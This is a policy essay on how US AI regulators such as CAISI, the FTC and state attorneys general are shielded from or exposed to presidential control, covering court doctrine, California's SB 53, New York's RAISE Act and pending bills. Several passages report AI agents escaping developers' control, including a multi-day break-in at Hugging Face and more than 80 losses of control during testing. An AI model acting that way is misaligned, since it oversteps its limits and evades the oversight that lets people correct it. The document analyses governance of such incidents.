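Justice Elena Kagan made the most influential policy argument for presidential control in *Presidential Administration* (2001), which Roberts quoted in *Slaughter*. She described how Bill Clinton, for whom she had worked, gave agencies public instructions and took credit for the results. She argued that this made government more accountable, because voters know who the president is, and more effective, because a president can set priorities across agencies and overcome delay. She did not claim that the Constitution requires such control, and she made an exception for agency decisions that resemble a trial between particular parties.

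Her argument about accountability works only if the public can see what the president did. Nina Mendelson, another law professor, found in *Disclosing "Political" Oversight of Agency Decision Making* (2010) that agencies rarely explained how White House review had changed their rules. White House control of AI policy has often been just as hard to see. Trump signed the June 2026 order on frontier models in public, so voters can judge him for it, but they learned of the instruction for CAISI to stop publishing only because someone told The Wall Street Journal.

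As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways so that transportation would be "no political football". As president, he found transportation policy incoherent and supported a single department under his control. Lewis told this story in his 2004 study to show how scattered authority hinders coordination, though he did not measure the effect. Presidential control is not enough to coordinate agencies, however. For *Inside the Administrative State* (2006), Lisa Bressman and Michael Vandenbergh interviewed former political appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency. Many described several White House offices pressing them at once, sometimes for different things. The AI disputes of 2026 were similar, since the officials competing over testing all answered to Trump.

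Speed is the advantage of political control that has the clearest evidence. The NRC moved quickly once the White House set deadlines, and the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 within about a day of Amazon's warning. But new presidents are usually in the greatest hurry in their first year, when senior career managers are most likely to leave.

The last argument is that presidents can rescue an agency from capture, in which it comes to serve its own staff or the industry it regulates. The evidence on purchasing officers partly supports the concern about staff. On industry, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Rachel Barkow has argued nearly the opposite. She wrote that Congress often made agencies independent because it feared one-sided pressure from wealthy companies, and concluded that the usual protections, such as limits on removal, are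 often not enough. A company that can't persuade an agency's staff may be able to persuade the president, as David Sacks's call about the June order suggests. Whether presidential control reduces capture therefore depends a lot on whom the president listens to.

### The case for insulation

The argument from expertise has the best statistical support. Lewis's 2007 study links better scores to managers who know their bureau and stay in charge, and Hanford shows how long it can take to replace specialists. But removal protection for commissioners does little to keep engineers. NRC commissioners formally had that protection when most of the agency's recent staff losses began.

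Insulating an agency from presidential control may also keep its rules steadier. The think tank AEI noted that White House review can make policy more consistent across agencies, but ties it more closely to changing political priorities. A reactor owner who plans for sixty years may prefer a slightly worse rule that lasts to one that suits the current president. AI developers plan over much shorter periods, so they might care less about this. Steadiness can also preserve mistakes. Critics had complained for decades about the NRC's slow licensing, and the agency's independence made this harder for any president to fix.

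The third argument is that independence makes an agency's findings more credible. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, calls an NRC license a "credible seal of approval" and attributes the public's trust partly to the commission's independence. This view is significant coming from a group that wants reactors built faster, because its members need foreign buyers and local residents to trust the license. The argument applies well to CAISI, which has little to offer besides its findings. None of the studies here tested it, though. A good test would compare how people react to the same finding from an independent agency and from a political one.

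Elected officials have a strong claim to decide how much risk from AI the country should accept, and voters can hold them responsible for that decision. They have a much weaker claim to decide what a test found or whether one company's safeguard meets a general standard. Separating these two kinds of decision reduces most of the disagreement, and Kagan's own exception for trial-like decisions lends some support to the distinction.

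### How far this applies to AI

CAISI is a small center that has been through only one change of president. Its directors left quickly, but so few people have held the job that chance or personal reasons could explain the departures. The large studies avoid this problem by combining data from hundreds of agencies, but most of those agencies do nothing like testing frontier models.

AI also changes faster than the technologies those agencies oversee. At Hanford, an engineer's knowledge of one site may stay useful for decades. Someone who tested AI models in 2023 would have to relearn most of the job by 2026, so regularly hiring people from AI companies might help CAISI more than long careers would. The knowledge worth keeping is probably narrower, such as how the classified tests work and which shortcuts developers have tried.

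Higher pay in industry makes it hard to tell whether staff leave for political reasons. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, and leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. A tester who leaves CAISI for OpenAI may want to escape White House pressure or to earn more. Exit interviews could help distinguish the two motives, but the government has published none.

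Permission to pay more might not solve the problem either. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers over hiring, salaries and bonuses. According to the GAO, the NRC gave 18 people a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses in two years, but did not use its powers to hire directly or set more flexible pay. Officials cited a reorganization and an unfinished workforce plan.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the United States has never had an independent AI regulator. Researchers can compare agencies that are insulated from presidential control with agencies that aren't, but they can't make that comparison for AI regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't provide an independent example either, because it is part of a government department.

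## What can courts, Congress and the states do when federal agencies do not enforce?

Courts can rarely make a federal agency enforce the law, and Congress can do little more than expose inaction unless it passes a new statute. States have more power, because a state attorney general can sue an AI developer without federal permission. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, while the FTC was still investigating the company. Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws in December 2025, but his administration does not appear to have won a court ruling against any of them.

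### Suing an agency that does nothing

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Larry Chaney and other death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and they sued when it declined. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency has to weigh each case against its budget and other priorities, which judges are badly placed to do. He added that an agency usually coerces nobody by doing nothing, and that prosecutors have long been free to drop cases.

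Judges can still intervene if a statute tells the agency when it must act. Rehnquist also left open what should happen if an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duties. Neither exception helps much with AI, because the FTC Act lets the commissioners decide whether a case would serve the public interest, and CAISI has no enforcement duties to abandon. An FTC chair who announced that the agency would never sue an AI developer might lose in court, but it would be almost impossible to challenge a chair who quietly brought no cases.

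People can also petition an agency to write a rule, and courts review refusals, though they give the agency a lot of leeway. In 1999 a group of organizations asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court found the refusal unlawful in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), eight years after the petition. If a petition about frontier models took as long, several generations of those models would be replaced before it was resolved.

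### Repealing a rule and reinterpreting a law

Courts are much stricter when an agency repeals a rule. Under Ronald Reagan, the federal car safety agency canceled a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set the cancellation aside, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court later explained in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must explain more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy.

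This protection has had almost no effect on federal AI safety policy, because agencies have finished so few rules. Biden's reporting requirement never became final, and the Rytr settlement was an order against one company. The November 2026 rule on AI chips is binding, but the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from this kind of review.

Agencies also now have less freedom to decide what their statutes mean. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading themselves. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently.

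*Loper Bright* limits agencies under presidents of either party. A future FTC that treated the release of a dangerous model as an "unfair" practice would have to convince judges that the FTC Act covers it. Ferguson's FTC faces the same burden with its theory that the Act overrides some state AI laws, and the Commerce Department would too if it argued again that using a chatbot is an export.

The ruling could make federal policy steadier, because a court's reading of a statute now lasts until Congress or a higher court changes it. Under the old approach, a new administration could replace its predecessor's reading with another reasonable one. But someone has to bring a case before a court can interpret the statute, and no court appears to have decided how far the FTC Act applies to the dangerous abilities of a frontier model.

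### Who has standing

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A future injury must usually be imminent. Someone who worries that a model will help a terrorist make a virus shares that worry with everyone else and cannot say when the attack will happen. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers were skeptical that anyone could sue before such a disaster.

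Standing doctrine favors companies that want less regulation over members of the public who want more. A company under a government order can nearly always show an injury, as Anthropic did when it challenged its supply-chain-risk designation, but people who think the government is too lenient usually can't. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who objected to looser federal rules on an abortion drug, because they did not prescribe it. A year earlier, it had ruled that two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests. Probably no one could have sued when CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations.

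A company that a model has already attacked, such as Hugging Face, has an obvious injury and could sue the developer for damages, but it still could not make the FTC act. A state attorney general who enforces state law in a state court avoids most of these obstacles.

### What Congress can do without a new regulatory law

Congress can pressure an agency under existing law in several ways, and members have used all the main ones on AI since 2025. They have learned some useful facts, but there is little evidence that they changed a decision.

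- **Appropriations.** Congress rejected the White House's proposed cut to NIST's 2026 budget, but that did not stop the agency from losing staff. A president may also refuse to spend what Congress provides. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit over it continued.

- **Hearings.** The public might never have learned that Commerce could act alone against Anthropic's models if a House committee had not questioned Jeffrey Kessler in July 2026. But the hearing did not lead Commerce to publish a standard.

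- **Information requests.** Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic 12 days after four members of Congress questioned them in a letter, but Commerce's daily talks with the company explain that better. Individual members can only ask. A subpoena has to come from a committee, and the majority party controls those. Senator Ted Budd's letter about CAISI had the same weakness.

- **Senate confirmation.** Senators can hold up a nominee until they get a promise or a document. They could do this with Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, but the office has an interim head, so a delay costs the White House little. The Senate has no vote at all on who directs CAISI.

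- **Inspectors general.** These are watchdogs inside departments who report to Congress as well as to the department's head. In January 2026 the one at the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that clinicians were using AI chatbots without a formal system for tracking risks to patients. The warning put the problem on record, but inspectors general cannot order a department to fix anything. Trump had fired about 17 of them a year earlier. A judge later found that he had broken the law by doing so, but did not reinstate them.

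The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out who told CAISI to stop publishing and why, but does not appear to have published a report on it.

### The duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law on frontier models. According to IAPP, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19. Hochul signed on condition that the legislature amend the bill to bring it closer to California's law.

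SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The state defines these as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must also publish a report with each new model. Large developers must summarize their risk assessments in that report and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using models inside the company, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection from retaliation.

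| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operated in New York |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
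| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |

This approach has the advantage of making a company's promise a legal duty. In California, a large developer that ignores its own framework can be fined. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for companies to write their own controls, but a company that ignores them breaks no specific law.

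The weakness is that the state sets no minimum for the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that a developer could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version. The advocacy group also criticized the lack of mandatory outside audits. A framework that does essentially nothing is unlikely, because it would embarrass the developer in front of customers and investors, but gradual weakening is a real possibility.

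### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 yet. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The group's founder found the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

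State officials said the Hugging Face break-in that July did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report under SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. A month later, with only days left in the legislative session, it asked California to extend the law to models still in training (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

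Attorney General Rob Bonta used older laws instead. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in a San Francisco court on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which resembles section 5 of the FTC Act, and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community.

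The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the agents' escape in the preceding weeks, after assuring the public that it monitored its tests closely. Attorney General Bonta says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

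OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has tested Bonta's allegations. It is also uncertain whether experiments inside a company count as a public nuisance when the known harm fell on particular victims. But the suit already includes a count of OpenAI's losses of control, which no federal agency had produced.

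New York has had nothing to enforce yet. The state opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Officials the president cannot fire

Bonta and James answer to the voters of their states. The president can't dismiss them, bind them to the US attorney general's interpretation of the law or move their lawyers into Schedule Policy/Career. They can still enforce state law against a developer that is on excellent terms with the White House.

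This makes them independent of the president but not of politics. Both are Democrats who have often fought the Trump administration in court. State officials can also decline to enforce a law for bad reasons, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. But when states can also act, more people would all have to decide against acting for a law to go unenforced. Florida, whose attorney general, James Uthmeier, is a Republican, became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing ChatGPT's risks, including risks to children. At least eight states had sued over harm to users before California filed its case about the break-in.

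### Trump's order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He argued that states were creating "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that was especially hard on start-ups, and that some were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models. He signed the order after attempts to pause state AI laws had failed in Congress. The Senate rejected one by 99 votes to 1 in July, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* noted, and another, in a defense bill, failed earlier in December.

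A president cannot cancel a state law, so Trump directed other officials to attack these laws indirectly. The text in the Federal Register has four main parts:

1. The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) is the memo that did so, dated January 9.
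2. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on it would lose some of the money left in a federal broadband program, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
3. After that list came out, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
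4. The FTC was to explain when its own statute overrides state laws on what models say, which led to its July 2026 draft policy.

The funding threat is legally weak, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state grant conditions clearly, and Congress attached none about AI laws to the broadband program. The FCC would have to show that its powers over communications extend to AI models, and after *Loper Bright*, judges would not defer to the agency's interpretation of the law. It is unclear whether any state has lost money under the order.

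Trump also told the commerce secretary to look for laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. This is probably the greatest danger to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both mainly require disclosure.

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defended the order by saying that the administration would target only the most burdensome laws and leave child safety alone, according to Tech Policy Press. But the order's exception for child safety applies only to a bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft, and does not limit the task force.

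### The lawsuits and their results

The Justice Department acted within four months, although the law firm Baker Botts had expected the task force to move slowly. Baker Botts thought Commerce would first have to refer a state law to the task force, but the order does not require a referral. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Another firm, Proskauer, thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

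Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May the legislature replaced the law, so the administration got a change without a ruling. The administration wasn't solely responsible, because Colorado's legislators had been trying to amend the law before anyone sued.

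xAI did worse in its next case, against Minnesota. The state banned tools that generate realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued days before the ban took effect on August 1. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). But he relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

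Before the task force existed, xAI had also sued California over a different law, which makes developers describe their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In March 2026, a judge declined to block the law. The same arguments could work against a requirement that frontier developers publish their safety frameworks.

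The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It may be waiting for a better case, or it may have trouble finding a developer willing to support a challenge. OpenAI now wants California's law strengthened and has backed the New York and Illinois laws.

### Continuity or a patchwork?

The argument for relying on states is that their laws don't end when a president leaves office. SB 53 requires the same framework whoever is president, while the federal testing duties in Biden's order lasted 448 days. State legislatures can also change their laws, as Colorado's did before its law took full effect, but they have to vote on the change in public.

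The argument that state laws form a patchwork is weak for frontier safety so far. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois's takes effect in 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scopes of the California and New York laws as identical apart from a few qualifiers. A developer could meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 when lives are in danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that New York had harmonized its law with California's, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks. Trump's concern for start-ups is also misplaced here, because the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

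His argument is stronger for AI laws in general. States have passed different rules on discrimination, chatbots, synthetic images and training data, and a small company that sells nationwide may have to follow them all. The frontier laws could also diverge if each legislature responds to the latest incident in its own way. Congress could solve this by passing one national standard, but it has not done so, and preempting the state laws first would leave no enforceable rule written for frontier safety.

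Similar laws do not guarantee similar enforcement, though. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts like OpenAI's within days, but Bonta has not announced a suit against either company. He may have good reasons, such as the number of OpenAI's incidents or its response to his subpoenas. Outsiders can at least read his complaint and compare the cases, which they can't do with the FTC's investigation or the classified federal tests.

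States also have much less technical capacity than the federal government. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence about AI risks for later policies, and concludes that California needs stronger evaluators to check what companies tell it. No state can run the NSA's tests or learn what foreign spies are doing with a model. States could make better use of the information they receive by pooling it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

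## How would the bills before Congress protect an AI regulator from political control?

The three main proposals of late 2026 would give a federal AI regulator a lot of power over companies but little protection from the president. All of them put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. Their better safeguards rely on people outside the federal government, such as private evaluators and state attorneys general, who could act if the regulator did not. Congress could still add safeguards after *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let the president fire FTC commissioners at will, but most of these would expose a president's interference without preventing it.

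### The three proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. They introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on July 23, which was fast for Congress, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

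Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who does the testing and what happens if the government does nothing.

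| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Can a developer release a model without federal approval? | Yes, unless the government blocks it | No | Yes, if it meets federal standards and the commerce secretary does not block it |
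| Binding federal safety standards | None | A model needs approval | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

An independent verification organization is a private body that checks a developer's safety measures. Under the July version of FRONTIER, it would need a license from the Commerce Department.

The SAFE draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The earlier test matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of the developer's AI research. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

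Another bill, from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This would not insulate the power from political control, because the president also controls that department. A draft under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026). Overriding those laws would remove state enforcers, over whom the president has the least power.

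### Who would run the regulator, and with what money

In the July version of FRONTIER, an under secretary of commerce would have run the regulator. The commerce secretary would have appointed this person, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Most under secretaries need Senate confirmation, so this would have removed one of the few chances senators get to question a nominee. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the July bill created the regulator in a single line of its definitions. If a statute barely specifies an office's structure, the secretary can decide its size and whom it reports to.

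None of the three proposals appears to protect the regulator's head from dismissal. Congress might try to add such protection under the surviving exception for lower-ranking officers with limited duties, but an official who can keep a major company's product off the market would be hard to fit within that exception. Even if courts upheld the protection, the president could still dismiss the secretary, who holds the power to block a model in both the SAFE draft and the July version of FRONTIER.

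The June draft had the most definite funding. It would have given CAISI $300 million for three years of work, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Split evenly, that would be $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's current budget. But Congress still has to appropriate authorized money each year, and NIST's recent losses show that an agency can shrink even when it gets the money.

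### Writing CAISI into law

A separate Obernolte bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in statute. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Under the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026), the commerce secretary "shall establish" the center within NIST no later than 60 days after the bill becomes law. The bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

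This would stop a president from abolishing CAISI by order. It would not have prevented most of what happened to the center in 2026, when officials changed its directors and told it to stop publishing, because they could do both to a center that Congress had created. The June draft would also have written CAISI into law, but it let the secretary appoint the director, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

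The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representative George Whitesides, would require CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. CAISI could also ask companies how much of that work they do without human review, according to Whitesides's office, which is weaker than being able to demand the figures. But the duty to track the trend would make it harder for a future director to drop the subject.

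### Protections still open to Congress

Congress can require the head of an agency to have relevant experience, provided the president still has a real choice of candidates. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have a background in emergency management. In 2025 the administration put David Richardson, who had no such background, in charge of the agency without nominating him for the post. A qualification rule is therefore weak unless Congress also limits how long a temporary head can serve.

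Deadlines and duties written as "shall" are easier to enforce if they require one specific step. The July version of FRONTIER, for example, gave the regulator 180 days to start three sets of rules. Although a court can't order an agency to supervise AI well, it can order the agency to issue a rule that a statute requires by a certain date. This often takes years.

The word "shall" also limits discretion in enforcement less than it appears to. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court decided that police still had discretion under a Colorado law that said they "shall arrest" people who violate restraining orders. A judge might well read "the secretary shall block any dangerous model" the same way, especially since someone has to decide what counts as dangerous.

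A duty to publish is probably the best protection inside the executive branch. Publication is a specific step, and people can often sue over information that a law entitles them to, so standing is less of an obstacle than usual. In March 2025 the White House budget office took down a website where a 2022 law required it to post its spending decisions. Two watchdog groups sued and won, and the office restored the site that August. If the law had required CAISI to publish its evaluations, someone could have brought a similar case in June 2026.

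But an appointee could comply by publishing a softened version. Congress could make this harder by requiring publication of the test scores and a report signed by the staff who ran the tests. The July version of FRONTIER instead exempted assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, according to PolicyRisk. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since these reports may describe how to defeat a safeguard, but Congress could have protected those details and still required the conclusions to be public.

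Reports sent directly to Congress are similarly useful when the subject is classified. But the Justice Department has long argued that Congress cannot stop the president from reviewing what subordinates tell Congress, and *Slaughter* strengthens that argument. Congress can therefore be more confident of receiving a report than of receiving the version the staff wrote.

Fees from companies would free a regulator from annual budget fights in Congress, but not from White House control. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly appropriation, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, declined to request its next installment. Fees would help more if the law set the amount and required the regulator to collect and spend it.

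Understaffing can also make a regulator ineffective, even if it has strong legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzed a blueprint in which developers could go ahead once a review deadline had passed. It concluded that such a review requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A president could weaken such a system with a hiring freeze, without giving anyone an improper instruction.

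### Protection from outside the federal government

Private auditors have an advantage over federal testers because the president can't fire them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, also expects them to keep up with the technology better than fixed rules would, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. But auditors who need a Commerce license could lose it, and their business, if they embarrass the administration. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit the grounds for revoking a license and give auditors a quick appeal.

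Auditors may also depend on the companies they examine. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover. Although government testing would depend less on the labs, it would be less independent of the president after *Slaughter*. Congress could require both audits and government testing for the most dangerous models, so that the White House or a developer would have to influence two sets of people to hide a result.

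State enforcement offers stronger protection from political control. The June draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules and see companies' non-public reports, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). In exchange, it would have banned some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which protects existing laws such as California's and New York's. The best arrangement would probably do the same and also give states access to companies' non-public reports, as in the June draft, since states have few technical staff.

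Lawsuits by injured parties are the hardest protection for a president to remove. The White House cannot order a hospital to drop its case against a developer, and a later president cannot settle the case on the hospital's behalf. Someone has to be harmed before a suit can be brought, although a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it.

The SAFE draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in better than it fits an attack by a criminal who deliberately uses a model. The July version of FRONTIER was much narrower. It gave verifiers broad immunity and provided a right to sue only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

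Whistleblowers could reveal a finding that everyone in authority wanted to hide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Congress could let them report to state officials and congressional committees, and sue if they lose their jobs.

A more ambitious option is to put some of the testers in the legislative branch. Congress already has the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. *Slaughter* appears to allow a congressional testing office that examines models and publishes its findings, but the office could not block a release or fine anyone, because those are executive powers. Elected officials would keep the power to act but would no longer control what the public learns.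 None of the three main proposals would create such an office.

### A dangerous model the president wants released

Suppose the bill is fully in force, and federal staff find that a new model can attack power grids with little human help and that its safeguards are easy to defeat. The president wants an American company to beat a Chinese rival to market, and tells the commerce secretary to allow the release without a warning.

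Under FRONTIER, the secretary could allow the model's release by doing nothing, because the bill has no binding safety standard and the developer can lawfully release the model unless Commerce stops it. If the terms of the July version still applied, the developer would have to publish its own report on the model, but the public would have no right to the verifier's assessment. California could sue if the developer had broken its published safety framework. A lawsuit to make Commerce act would probably fail.

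The president would need to do more under MONITOR, because the model cannot go on sale until someone approves it. A determined president could still replace an official who refused to sign, but a named official would have to make the decision. Courts review approvals more readily than inaction, and a judge could set one aside if Commerce had ignored the test results without a good explanation. The challenger would still need standing, which the operator of a threatened power grid or a rival developer that had lost sales might have. Nobody could sue in time without knowing about the finding, so MONITOR would work much better if it required a summary of the evidence to be published with each approval.

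SAFE would give the government the most information and the most control over it, since the evaluators work for the president. The secretary could decline to block a release, and the staff who found the danger could not block it themselves. However, releasing a model that failed the federal standards would still be illegal whatever the secretary thought, and the bill provides civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government normally has five years to seek such penalties, so the next administration could bring the case. A cautious company might therefore hold back the model even if the president invited its release. If the model later attacked someone by itself, the victim could also sue.

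If Congress passed only a bill that wrote CAISI into law, CAISI's staff could document the danger and tell their superiors, but the developer could still release the model. The public would hear about the finding only if the law required CAISI to publish it.

### A safe model the president wants blocked

In the reverse case, the tests find nothing seriously wrong with a model, but its developer has criticized the president, who wants it kept off the market.

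MONITOR would make this easiest, because the regulator could leave the application unanswered. A court can order an agency to stop delaying, but judges usually give agencies plenty of time, and a frontier model can lose much of its value in a few months. A short deadline and a written explanation for every refusal would help. But if the model could go on sale automatically when the deadline passed, a president could use the deadline to get a dangerous model released.

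Even so, the developer might be better off than it is now. Hashim and colleagues described MONITOR as in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system with an unpublished framework. Under a licensing law with public criteria, the developer could show that it had met them and that a rival had been treated differently.

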